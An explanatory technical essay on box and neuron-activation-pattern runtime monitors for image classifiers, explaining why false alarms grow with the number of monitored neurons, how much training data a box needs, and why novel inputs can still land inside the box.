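# Coarseness of neural network activation monitors and the curse of dimensionality

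## What does an activation monitor store, and what makes it coarse or fine?

An activation monitor runs alongside a neural network and checks whether the network's internal values on a new input resemble those it produced on its training data. It accepts the network's answer if they do and raises an alarm if they don't. This is useful because an ordinary classifier with ten output classes must assign every input to one of them, even a picture of something that belongs to none, and it may do so with high confidence. Much of the work on these monitors has focused on perception in cars and aircraft, where an alarm can trigger a more cautious manoeuvre.

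The monitor stores a simple region enclosing the internal values that the training data produced, rather than the data itself, which keeps it small and fast. Any such region also includes values that no training input produced, and its coarseness is the amount of this excess. A monitor that is too coarse accepts strange inputs, while one that is too fine raises alarms on ordinary inputs. It is not obvious that any level of coarseness avoids both problems when the monitor covers many neurons at once.

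### Layers, neurons and feature vectors

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes a new list to the layer after it. In an image classifier, the first list holds the pixel values and the last holds one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction.

Each number that a layer puts out is the value of one neuron. To compute it, the neuron multiplies every incoming number by a fixed weight, adds up the products (usually together with a constant), and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces the rest with zero:

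$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$$

A sum of 0.3 stays 0.3, and a sum of −0.3 becomes 0. A neuron is active if its value is above zero. Training sets the weights, and the monitor doesn't change them.

An engineer sets up a monitor by picking a layer and d neurons in it (often all of them). The values of those neurons on one input form that input's feature vector, and the monitor then operates only on feature vectors.

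### Building the region and testing against it

After the network is trained, the engineer runs the training data through it again and records the predicted class and feature vector for each input. In the standard method, the engineer then discards the inputs that the network misclassified, groups the remaining vectors by class, and builds a region for each class. Two kinds of region are most common in the literature.

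One is the box. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, note the lowest and the highest value that each neuron took within the class. If V is the pile of vectors for a class, the box for that class is

$$B = [a_1, b_1] \times \dots \times [a_d, b_d], \qquad a_i = \min_{v \in V} v_i, \quad b_i = \max_{v \in V} v_i$$

and a vector is inside if every one of its d values lies in the matching interval. A single value out of range is enough to put the vector outside. The attraction is cost. A box on a 40-neuron layer is 80 numbers, however many images went into it, and checking a vector takes at most 80 comparisons. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, considered more flexible shapes and settled on boxes largely for this reason.

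The other kind is the pattern set, which *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) introduced for layers with ReLU. It keeps only whether each neuron was active, recording 1 if the value is above zero and 0 otherwise. A feature vector thus becomes a string of d bits, and the monitor stores every string that occurred in the class. It stores them in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph in which looking up a string takes a number of steps proportional to d. The monitor can also accept strings that differ from a stored one in up to r bits, where r is the Hamming radius.

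When the network classifies a new input, the monitor reads the feature vector and checks only whether it lies in the region of the predicted class. If it does, the monitor accepts the prediction. If not, the monitor raises an alarm, even if the vector lies in another class's region. This is sensible because the network may have classified the input as a cat while its internal values look like those of a dog.

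Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, describes the simplest variant of the recipe, which builds a single region around the whole training set rather than one per class. Practice also differs on misclassified training inputs. Henzinger and colleagues leave them out but do not consider the choice crucial for detecting novelty. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue for leaving them out because the network's internal values on a misclassified image probably do not look like those of the rest of the class, so it makes little sense to force the monitor to accept them. Wu and colleagues build additional boxes around the vectors that the network wrongly assigned to a class, and the monitor outputs "uncertain" when a new vector lies both in one of those boxes and in a box for correct predictions.

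In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use only correct detections to build a box monitor for a network that finds runways in images taken during landing.

### An example with two neurons

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the box with a toy network, a two-neuron layer and nine training inputs, four from one class (call it A) and five from another (B). The feature vectors are:

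- class A: (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48)
- class B: (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

The minimum and maximum values of each neuron give the box [0.30, 0.52] × [0.45, 0.51] for class A and [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39] for class B. The same vectors also give a pattern set for each class. Both neurons are active on every input of class A, so A's set contains only the string 11. In class B, the first neuron is active on two inputs and silent on three, so B's set contains 11 and 01.

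Now take some new inputs, invented for illustration, and run both tests, with no Hamming radius for the patterns.

| Feature vector | Predicted class | Box | Pattern set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50) | A | accept | accept |
| (0.45, 0.30) | A | alarm | accept |
| (0, 0.35) | A | alarm | alarm |
| (0, 0.35) | B | accept | accept |
| (0.30, 0.51) | A | accept | accept |
| (0.53, 0.48) | A | alarm | accept |

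Whether a vector passes depends on the predicted class. For example, (0, 0.35) passes if the network predicts B but fails if it predicts A. The pattern set for A is much coarser than the box here because it accepts any vector with two positive values, however large.

The last two rows show that A's box can accept one vector and reject another that is closer to the training data. It accepts (0.30, 0.51), which lies in a corner of the box, 0.06 from the nearest training vector, but rejects (0.53, 0.48), which is only 0.01 from one. The box checks each neuron separately, so it accepts a low first value together with a high second value even though no training input combined them. Wu and colleagues call such unoccupied room inside a box "white space". The box also has no margin beyond the recorded extremes, so a familiar input that goes slightly past one sets off an alarm.

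Dividing by class already removes a lot of white space. A single box around all nine vectors would be [0, 0.52] × [0.27, 0.51], with an area of about 0.125, whereas the two class boxes together cover 0.018, roughly a seventh of that. (Clustering, which splits a class into several groups with a box for each, takes the same idea further.)

Boxes and pattern sets both contain every vector used to build them, so the monitor never raises an alarm on the training inputs that produced those vectors. An alarm therefore means that the input produced either a pattern not recorded for the predicted class or, with a box, a neuron value outside the recorded range. Acceptance does not guarantee that any recorded input produced a similar vector, as the corner of A's box shows.

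### False alarms and misses

A monitor raises a false alarm when it flags a familiar input, one that comes from the distribution or the classes on which the network trained. It makes a miss when it accepts a novel input, one from outside them. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share of novel inputs that it accepts. The detection rate is one minus the miss rate.

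These definitions are awkward when the network misclassifies a familiar input. Suppose a digit classifier classifies a sloppy 7 as a 1, and the monitor flags it. The definitions above count this as a false alarm because the 7 isn't novel, but a user would still want the warning because the prediction was wrong.

Authors disagree about whether to judge a monitor by the novelty of the input or by the correctness of the prediction. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, ask only whether the input came from the training distribution. Henzinger and colleagues present their monitor as a novelty detector, but they score it by whether the prediction was correct, so the flagged 7 counts as a success and an accepted one as a miss. Wu and colleagues noticed this and proposed keeping a separate tally for each output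 class. Guérin and colleagues argue that correctness is always the right standard, because wrong predictions cause the harm and novelty is only a proxy for them. They add that the boundary of novelty is vague. If someone gradually brightens a photograph of a cat, there is no clear point at which it becomes novel, but it is still possible to check whether the network classifies it as a cat. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also uses correctness as the standard.

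I

n practice the choice moves the numbers. Imagine 1,000 familiar inputs, of which the network misclassifies 50, and a monitor that flags 30 of those 50 along with 20 of the other 950. Scored by novelty, it has a false alarm rate of 5% (50 in 1,000). Scored by correctness, the same monitor has a rate of about 2.1% (20 in 950), and the 30 flagged errors go down as detections. So rates from two papers are not comparable until one has checked how each paper counts. Guérin and colleagues seem right about what a user ultimately wants, but novelty is closer to what a box can test. If the feature vector of the sloppy 7 lies in the middle of the vectors for 1, a region drawn around the 1s cannot catch the mistake.

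### "Abstract enough, but not too abstract"

Cheng and colleagues first stated the coarseness problem in their 2018 paper. They write that the stored region should be "abstract enough, but not too abstract", and they describe a useless monitor at each extreme.

At the fine end, the region holds little besides the recorded vectors. In the toy example, that would mean storing A's four points and accepting only exact matches. Practically every new input then counts as unseen, familiar or not, so the false alarm rate approaches 100% and the miss rate approaches zero. At the coarse end, the region includes everything the network could plausibly produce. The monitor never raises an alarm, so the false alarm rate is zero and the miss rate is 100%. In the toy example, a Hamming radius of 1 is enough to expand B's pattern set from two strings to all four possible ones, after which the monitor cannot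 flag any prediction of B.

Each extreme is perfect on one of the two error rates, so neither rate is very informative alone. If a monitor flagged a random 10% of inputs, its false alarm rate and detection rate would both be 10%. A region is useful only to the extent that its detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate.

### What the designer can adjust

A designer can choose how finely the region follows the recorded vectors, how many neurons it covers, and which layer those neurons belong to.

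If one region lies entirely inside another, the larger one accepts everything the smaller one does and possibly more. Making a monitor coarser by enlarging its region therefore never raises the false alarm rate and never lowers the miss rate. Widening every interval of a box or raising the Hamming radius enlarges the region. Replacing one box per class with several smaller ones inside it, or recording more detail per neuron, has the opposite effect. Cheng shows how to use two bits per neuron, which divide its range into four intervals instead of the two in an on-off pattern.

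The same logic applies to the number of neurons monitored. An ignored neuron may take any value, so monitoring it adds a condition that inputs must meet, and every input rejected before is still rejected. Monitoring more neurons should therefore produce more false alarms and fewer misses, both for boxes and, at a fixed Hamming radius, for pattern sets. This argument doesn't show how large either effect will be. If novel inputs stay within a neuron's usual range, monitoring that neuron adds false alarms without detecting any novel inputs.

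Changing the layer is different, because the values in one layer are not a subset of the values in another and neither region contains the other. The change might therefore lower both errors or raise both. Layers close to the output are usually expected to work better. Henzinger and colleagues explicitly assume that these layers carry high-level information, and that their values are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes. If this holds, the vectors of a class lie close together, so a tight region covers new familiar inputs and reduces false alarms without necessarily increasing misses. However, the assumption concerns only the classes in the training data and does not establish that a novel input will land away from all of them. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, observe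 that the methods they survey are largely generic and do not specify which layer to monitor.

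## Why do false alarms grow with the number of monitored neurons?

A tight box has no margin, so some ordinary new input will eventually go slightly past one of its limits. This is rare for a single neuron but more likely with many, because each neuron adds limits to exceed.

Laboratory medicine has the same problem. Doctors often judge a patient's health on several measurements at once (Lucagbo and Mathew, 2024, *Nonparametric Rectangular Prediction Regions for Setting Reference Regions in Laboratory Medicine*). The usual reference interval for a blood test covers 95% of healthy people. If healthy people take 20 tests with independent results, the chance that all 20 results fall inside their intervals is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so about 64% of them would get at least one abnormal result. A box monitor's intervals are much wider than these, but it has many more of them.

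### One neuron

Take the values of one neuron on n training inputs and on one new familiar input. Suppose that the n + 1 inputs are exchangeable, meaning that they came from the same source in no particular order and any of them could equally well have been the new one. Ignore ties for now. One of the n + 1 values is the largest, and the chance that it belongs to the new input is 1/(n + 1). The same goes for the smallest. The new value therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability

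$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

which is about 0.2% for n = 1,000. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter. A neuron with a long tail produces larger overshoots than one without, but not more frequent ones.

The idea comes from industrial quality control. The biographical entry *Wilks, S. S* credits the statistician Samuel Wilks with inventing tolerance limits after Walter Shewhart asked how to make guarantees about mass-produced lots. Tolerance limits are bounds, computed from a sample, that enclose a stated share of the population. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) provided graphs that let an engineer read off this share, with examples for one and two variables.

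### Many neurons

If the neurons are independent, their probabilities of staying in range multiply, and the expected false alarm rate is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d \approx 1 - e^{-2d/n}$$

Real neurons are not independent, but a counting argument gives a limit that holds for any dependence between them. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, uses it in a proof about classifiers that may decline to answer, which fills in the details of a result from *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023). Put the n + 1 feature vectors together and ask which of them would lie outside a box built from the other n. A vector does so only if it alone holds the lowest or the highest value of some neuron. There are 2d such extremes, so at most 2d of the n + 1 vectors qualify. The new vector is equally likely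 to be any of the n + 1, so its chance of being outside is at most

$$\frac{2d}{n+1}$$

The rate reaches this limit when every extreme belongs to a different vector, for instance if each unusual input pushes just one neuron to an extreme. If all the neurons instead rise and fall together, the same two vectors hold all the extremes, and the rate stays at 2/(n + 1) no matter how many neurons the monitor covers. Real layers presumably fall between these two cases.

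The argument is easy to check on class A of the toy network, whose four vectors were (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The first holds the minimum of both neurons, the second holds the maximum of the second neuron, and the fourth holds the maximum of the first. Leave out any one of these three, and it lies outside the box of the remaining vectors. Only (0.40, 0.48) lies inside. So three in four would have set off an alarm had they arrived late, and the formula for independent neurons with n = 3 and d = 2 also gives 75%. (The exact agreement is luck, since four vectors can only give multiples of 25%.)

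The table below gives the expected false alarm rate for two training set sizes. MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits in ten classes, has about 6,000 training images per class. GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or about 900 per class.

| Inputs per region (n) | Neurons (d) | All neurons move together | Independent neurons | Limit under any dependence |
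|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 512 | 0.2% | 64% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2,048 | 0.2% | 98% | 100% |
| 6,000 | 40 | 0.03% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 6,000 | 512 | 0.03% | 16% | 17% |
| 6,000 | 2,048 | 0.03% | 49% | 68% |

While d is small compared with n, the independent rate is close to 2d/n, so it doubles when the number of neurons doubles and halves when the amount of training data doubles. With 2,048 neurons and 1,000 training inputs, the box has 4,096 bounds and only 1,000 vectors to set them. If the neurons are independent, nearly every vector sets at least one bound and would therefore be flagged by a box built from the other 999. The curse of dimensionality thus raises the false alarm rate, because with enough neurons almost every ordinary input has an extreme value on at least one of them.

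The d in these formulas is the total number of monitored neurons. A monitor that has one box per layer and requires every layer to accept works like a single box over all those neurons. Henzinger and colleagues tried every combination of the last three hidden layers of a network on MNIST and found that warnings increased with the number of layers, as the formula predicts. Most of the extra warnings were correct, though, as one would hope when n is in the thousands and d is modest.

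### Neurons that cannot go below zero

If a ReLU neuron was silent on at least one training input, the lower end of its interval is 0, and no later value can fall below it. A false alarm can then come only from the upper end, which a new value exceeds with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For d independent neurons of this kind the expected rate is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^d \approx 1 - e^{-d/n}$$

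and the limit under any dependence falls to d/(n + 1). The correction halves the exponent, which is not the same as halving the rate. With n = 1,000, the rate for 40 neurons drops from 7.7% to 3.9%, but for 512 neurons it only drops from 64% to 40%, and for 2,048 neurons from 98% to 87%. With n = 6,000 the three rates are 0.7%, 8% and 29%.

Shared zeros are also ties, which the argument for one neuron ignored. Ties cannot raise the false alarm rate, because a new value that equals the recorded maximum is still inside the box. So 2/(n + 1) is now an upper limit instead of an exact value. Scheffe and Tukey (1945), in *Non-Parametric Estimation. I. Validation of Order Statistics*, modified tolerance limits that had assumed a continuous distribution so that they hold for any distribution.

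The correction applies if the monitor reads the values after the ReLU. A monitor has the two-sided rate if it reads the sums before the ReLU, or if the layer's activation function has no lower bound.

### How much data a box needs

Turned round, the limit under any dependence says how many training inputs each region needs. To keep the expected false alarm rate at or below α, it is enough to have about

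$$n \approx \frac{2d}{\alpha}$$

inputs, or d/α if every neuron has a floor at zero. For 512 two-sided neurons and a rate of 5%, that means 20,480 inputs for every class, and for a rate of 1% it means 102,400. For 40 neurons with a floor at zero, 4,000 inputs are enough for 1%, and MNIST has that many per class. (Splitting a class into several boxes divides its inputs among them, so each box has a smaller n.)

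These are averages over all the training sets an engineer might have drawn, and any particular set could be unlucky. Learning theory offers a stronger guarantee, that the box's false alarm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, derives such a guarantee for rectangles in the plane, following a textbook by Kearns and Vazirani. The learner sees points from inside an unknown rectangle and draws the tightest rectangle around them, which is how a box monitor works. The argument for d neurons is as follows.

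1. At the lower end of each neuron's distribution, mark off a strip that contains a share ε/(2d) of familiar inputs, and do the same at the upper end. The 2d strips together contain at most a share ε.
2. If at least one training input lands in each strip, the box extends into every strip. Whatever it leaves out then lies within the strips, so the false alarm rate is at most ε.
3. The chance that n independent inputs all miss a given strip is (1 − ε/(2d))ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nε/(2d)).
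4. The chance that they miss at least one of the 2d strips is at most 2d times as large. It is no more than δ if

$$n \ge \frac{2d}{\epsilon} \ln \frac{2d}{\delta}$$

With 512 neurons and both ε and δ at 5%, this comes to about 203,000 inputs per region, ten times the number for the expected rate. Most of that gap comes from the proof technique, which insists on a hit in every single strip. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) proves that the tightest-fit rule does not need the logarithm of d. As *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) states the result, the required number grows in proportion to

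$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(v + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where v is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of shapes is. For boxes v is 2d.

That result leaves the constant open, but scenario optimisation, a method engineers use to fit shapes to sampled data with guarantees, supplies one. *Reachability of Linear Uncertain Systems* (2021) gives a bound that amounts to n ≥ (2/ε)(m + ln(1/δ)), where m is the number of adjustable quantities in the shape. A box has two per neuron, so m = 2d, and the example needs about 41,000 inputs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses a sharper condition. Applied to a box that must contain all its samples, it reads

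$$\sum_{i=0}^{2d-1} \binom{n}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{n-i} \le \delta$$

and about 21,500 inputs satisfy it in the example. This is only 5% more than the 20,480 for the expected rate, so with hundreds of neurons an unlucky training set is a minor worry.

The difference between keeping the false-alarm rate low on average and keeping it low with high confidence matters more when the box covers few neurons. With a single two-sided neuron, 199 inputs bring the expected rate down to 1%, but it takes 473 to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than that. For boxes with many neurons, the simple rule of 2d/α inputs is close enough for planning, at least if the exchangeability assumption holds.

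### Can a box converge?

A claim by Henzinger and colleagues seems to conflict with all this. They call a box converged if no further input of a known class would enlarge it, and they prove that when a monitor with converged boxes rejects a prediction, the input does not belong to the predicted class. They conclude that false warnings occur only before convergence and indicate a need for more training data.

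The proposition is true, but it follows almost immediately from the definition of a converged box. Such a box contains every vector that a correctly classified input of the class can produce, so a vector outside it must come from something else. The proposition is useful in practice only if boxes actually converge.

The bounds of a box do converge in some cases. The lower bound of a ReLU neuron converges as soon as one training input makes the neuron output zero. The upper bound would also converge with an activation function that caps its output, provided that familiar inputs reach the cap. A box also converges if the network only receives a small, fixed set of inputs and the training data includes them all.

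If the values vary continuously, it does not. The probability that the next value is a new extreme is 2/(n + 1) for every n, and that is never zero. A neuron with unbounded values, such as normally distributed ones, always has room above its current maximum. A bounded range isn't enough either: with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the recorded maximum creeps towards 1 without getting there. (The overshoots then become tiny, so a slight widening of the box removes nearly all of these alarms.)

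A digital image has finitely many pixels and brightness levels, so every neuron does have a largest possible value. But a 28 × 28 greyscale image with 256 levels can take more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ forms. No data set will come close to including them all, so the continuous model is the better guide for any realistic n.

As the data grows from n inputs to 2n, the expected number of new extremes for one two-sided neuron is the sum of 2/(k + 1) over the added inputs, which is about 2 ln 2, or 1.4, for every doubling. The bounds of a box over 40 such neurons should therefore change about 55 times between 1,000 and 2,000 inputs, and about 55 times again between one million and two million. Heinzler adds up the same probabilities over a stream of T inputs and gets a total of at most 2d log T, which grows very slowly but without limit.

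So collecting more data is good advice, since doubling the data roughly halves a low false alarm rate, but it cannot guarantee a box with no false alarms. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes a similar distinction for methods that use sampled runs to estimate the set of states a system can reach. Some of these methods guarantee high coverage with high confidence, but this alone does not ensure that they recover the shape of the actual set. Likewise, a box can cover 99.9% of familiar inputs while its bounds are still far from their final positions.

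The experiments in the 2019 paper don't settle the matter. To simulate convergence, Henzinger and colleagues extended the boxes with test images of the known classes and then ran the monitor on the whole test set. False warnings disappeared, as they expected. But a box never rejects a vector that helped to build it, so this would have happened whether or not the boxes had converged. A third batch of images, used neither for training nor for testing, would have shown whether false warnings come back. (The experiment does establish something else of interest, which is that the extra data often barely reduced the detection of novel classes.)

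The formula explains their results on traffic signs better than the idea of convergence does. GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, which they considered too few for the boxes to converge, so they clustered more coarsely and widened every box by 10%. The last hidden layer of that network has 84 neurons. If the neurons are independent and their values have a floor at zero, the expected false alarm rate from this layer alone is about 8% with 1,000 inputs per box and about 1.4% with 6,000. The difference between GTSRB and MNIST here comes from the ratio of neurons to inputs, and it would appear even if the boxes had converged for neither data set.

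### Why new inputs may do worse than the formula

Exchangeability is the only assumption behind every rate above, and the standard way of building a monitor violates it. The bounds of the box come from the same inputs used to train the network's weights, whereas new inputs had no influence on those weights. The network's values may therefore be more regular on its training inputs than on new ones.

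Accuracy figures from Henzinger and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be. On MNIST, their networks were 99% accurate on both training and test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training accuracy was 99%, but test accuracy ranged from 71% to 95%, depending on the number of classes the network had learned. Networks that do this much better on their training images clearly process them differently. But accuracy doesn't directly measure the ranges of individual neurons, so the gap is only indirect evidence that a larger number of familiar inputs will fall outside the box.

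Even a small difference in spread would matter, because the bounds are far out in the tails. Suppose a neuron's values are normally distributed, with a standard deviation 10% larger on new inputs than on the training inputs. With n = 1,000, the chance that a new value is out of range rises from 0.2% to nearly 0.5%. For 40 independent neurons, the false alarm rate rises from 7.7% to about 17%, although the difference in spread would be hard to see in a histogram of one neuron.

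The exchangeability assumption also fails for familiar inputs that the network misclassifies, because the standard monitor leaves out misclassified training inputs. The formula therefore applies only to new inputs that the network classifies correctly. The misclassified familiar inputs may well set off alarms more often.

A thousand video frames from ten drives contain far less variety than a thousand frames from a thousand drives. If the next frame comes from an eleventh drive, the effective n is closer to ten than to a thousand.

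An engineer can restore exchangeability by building the box from inputs that were not used to train the network. Henzinger and colleagues mention that the monitor's data need not be the network's training data, though they use the same data for both. Using separate data usually means a smaller n, because fewer inputs are set aside for the monitor than are used for training.

The other option is to keep the box as it is and measure its false alarm rate on inputs not used to train the network or build the box. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) does this for regions fitted to sampled system states, using the share of separate samples that fall outside the region to estimate the true rate. For a box monitor, the measured share also tests the assumption that the held-out and stored inputs are exchangeable. Under that assumption, dependence between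 neurons can move the expected rate only between 2/(n + 1) and 2d/(n + 1). If a 40-neuron box built from 6,000 images flags 10% of a large held-out set, against a limit of 1.3%, the held-out and stored images are almost certainly not exchangeable.

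## Why can a box that raises many false alarms still miss novel inputs?

A box monitor can flag many familiar inputs and still miss novel ones because the two errors occur in different places. A false alarm occurs when a familiar input's vector falls just outside one of the box's faces, which are set by the recorded extremes. A miss occurs when a novel input's vector lands in the interior. Henzinger and colleagues call a box too precise in the first case and too coarse in the second, and a single box can be both.

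### Empty space inside the box

Suppose that the familiar vectors fill a ball. The tightest box around it is a cube that touches the ball on every side, and for an even number of neurons d the ball takes up a share

$$\frac{(\pi/4)^{d/2}}{(d/2)!}$$

of the cube's volume. This is 79% for two neurons, 0.25% for 10, and about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for 20. The faces of the cube stay one radius away from the centre, but the corners are √d radii away, which for 40 neurons is more than six. Nearly all of the volume is out there, where no familiar vector goes.

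Correlated neurons leave even more of the box empty. Rescale every interval to run from 0 to 1, and suppose that on familiar inputs the d values never differ from one another by more than w. The share of the box that they can reach is then

$$d\,w^{d-1} - (d-1)\,w^d$$

Suppose each neuron's activation is scaled to run from 0 to 1 across the box, and the activations in the training data always lie within w = 0.1 of one another. The region that satisfies this correlation fills 19% of the box for two neurons and about 9 × 10⁻⁹ of it for ten. A novel input can break the correlation and still fall inside the box, where the monitor won't flag it.

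The empty space in the box makes misses possible, but how many occur depends on where novel inputs fall. If novel vectors were spread evenly over a surrounding box with sides twice as long, only one in 2ᵈ would land inside the monitor's box, where d is the number of neurons. For ten neurons, that is about one in a thousand.

### What lies in the corners

*Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies one part of this empty space. The paper marks off a thin strip at each end of every neuron's interval. Choosing one strip for each neuron defines a corner, so a box over d neurons has 2ᵈ corners. A corner is called supported if it contains at least one training vector, and unsupported otherwise. Almost all corners are unsupported because there are so many. A box over 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion, and the 60,000 training images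 of MNIST can support at most one in 18 million of them.

There are too many unsupported corners to list one by one, so the paper handles them as a set. The method encodes each training vector as a string with a fixed number of bits per neuron. A neuron's bits are all zeros if its value falls in the lower strip, all ones if it falls in the upper strip, and a mixture if it falls in between. A binary decision diagram stores these strings, as it does for pattern sets. Subtracting them from the set of all corners leaves the unsupported ones. The last step discards corners that differ from at least one training string in only a few bits, which leaves those far from all the training data.

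For an MNIST network with 40 monitored neurons, Cheng and colleagues picked 1,000 unsupported corners, drew ten points from each, and fed them through the rest of the network. The network assigned many of these points a high probability of belonging to one particular digit. The monitor would have accepted those points, so neither the box nor the network's confidence would flag them. The researchers then retrained only the layers after the monitored one, which left the box valid, so that the network would give every digit a probability of about 10% at such points. Test accuracy barely changed, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

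The experiment used points made up in feature space, so it doesn't show that real images reach these corners. The team also tried adjusting training images until their vectors fell into a chosen corner. This worked in some cases, and one image of a 1 ended up in a corner where the network read it as a 4. It could be difficult when the strips were narrow, and the team could not say whether suitable images existed at all. Corners in this strict sense are also a tiny part of the empty space. If each strip takes up 10% of its interval, all the corners of a 40-neuron box together hold 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸, of its volume. Everywhere else in the box, at least one neuron has a value between its two strips.

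### A model with two rates

The simplest way to see both errors together is to give each neuron two probabilities, p that its value leaves its interval on a familiar input and q that it does so on a novel one. If the neurons are independent, then

$$\text{false alarm rate} = 1-(1-p)^d, \qquad \text{detection rate} = 1-(1-q)^d$$

Take p = 0.002, the rate for a two-sided neuron with about 1,000 training inputs, and suppose novel inputs leave the interval five times as often, so q = 0.01.

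| Neurons (d) | False alarm rate | Detection rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.6% | 7.6 |
| 40 | 7.7% | 33% | 25 |
| 200 | 33% | 87% | 54 |
| 512 | 64% | 99% | 35 |

With 40 neurons, the monitor flags one familiar input in 13 and still misses two thirds of the novel ones. With 512, it catches nearly every novel input but also flags most of the familiar ones. Although each neuron is informative, no row achieves, for example, 90% detection with 5% false alarms. Changing the number of neurons only moves the monitor along a fixed curve of detection against false alarms. A better curve requires neurons with a higher ratio of q to p.

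The difference peaks at about 200 neurons, and the reason is easy to derive. Let F be the current false alarm rate and D the current detection rate. A new neuron can change the outcome only for inputs that the monitor still accepts. Among these, let p′ be the chance that the new neuron leaves its interval on a familiar input and q′ the same chance for a novel one. Adding it raises false alarms by (1 − F)p′ and detections by (1 − D)q′. The difference between the two rates therefore grows only if

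$$\frac{q'}{p'} > \frac{1-F}{1-D}$$

The right-hand side starts at 1, so adding any neuron that leaves its interval more often on novel inputs than on familiar ones helps. It rises to 1.4 at 40 neurons, 5 at 200, and about 62 at 512. By then so few novel inputs remain undetected that a neuron with a ratio of 5 mostly adds false alarms.

This condition treats a percentage point of false alarms and a percentage point of misses as equally bad. If only one input in 100 is novel and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side must be multiplied by 99, and in the example even the first neuron does more harm than good. If a miss is instead 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the multiplier falls to 0.99, which leaves the condition almost unchanged.

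### What correlation does to the model

The inequality doesn't require independence, because p′ and q′ refer only to inputs that have passed every other neuron. A neuron that duplicates an existing one has p′ = q′ = 0, so it changes neither rate. If all the neurons rise and fall together, the detection rate stays at 1% and the false alarm rate stays at 0.2%. Correlation therefore lowers both rates when it affects both kinds of input equally.

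Monitoring more neurons need not affect familiar and novel inputs equally. In the best case, a familiar input that pushes one neuron out of range tends to push out many others too, while each novel input pushes out only one or so, and which one varies between inputs. A few familiar inputs then account for all the false alarms, while the detections are spread over many novel inputs.

The reverse case is worse than anything in the table. Suppose each neuron leaves its interval with probability 0.1 on one novel input in ten, and never on the other nine. The average per neuron is still q = 0.01, but the detection rate can't exceed 10%, no matter how many neurons the monitor covers. If the familiar inputs behave as before, a box over 512 neurons flags 64% of familiar inputs and misses 90% of novel ones, which is worse than raising alarms at random at the same rate.

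### Why novel inputs often stay in range

Something like that case can plausibly arise with ReLU neurons, because their intervals usually start at zero and so have no effective lower limit. If every interval starts at zero, halving all the values of an accepted vector gives another accepted vector, and so does setting them all to zero. The box will then accept a novel input that activates the network only weakly.

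There is a good deal of evidence that many novel inputs do this. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, trained a network on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and counted how many neurons in its second-to-last layer had values above 1. Images from the six known classes had about 10 such neurons on average, and images from the other four had about 6. They hypothesised that the most successful novelty detectors of the time worked mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by detecting new ones. A network learns features that help distinguish its training classes, and an unfamiliar object has fewer of them.

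They tested this by blurring the object in each picture, but not the background, to find which neurons respond to the object. On the image the detector rated most novel, the predicted class's score fell by 6.2 points because neurons that normally respond to the object and raise that score were less active. The next-largest contribution, 1.1 points, came from neurons that become more active when an object is absent and lower the score. Their activations could exceed a box's upper limit. But across all 857 novel images, the missing familiar features accounted for virtually all the variation in the score.

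Dietterich and Guyer also compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random novel input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one (50% is chance). Using the highest class score as a sign of familiarity gave 88% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on ImageNette, a ten-class set of photographs. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the nearest class average relative to the usual spread, gave 60% and 45%. This distance accounts for correlations that a box ignores, so its poor results suggest that the features are part of the problem, not just the shape of the region.

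A box could flag many familiar inputs yet miss most novel ones if novel inputs activate neurons more weakly. Suppose a layer has 512 independent neurons with intervals starting at zero, and their values follow an exponential distribution on familiar inputs and the same distribution scaled down by 20% on novel ones. With 1,000 training inputs, a neuron's value exceeds its recorded maximum with probability 0.1% on a familiar input and 0.02% on a novel one. The box then flags about 40% of familiar inputs and about 10% of novel ones. Adding neurons would increase the number of false alarms.

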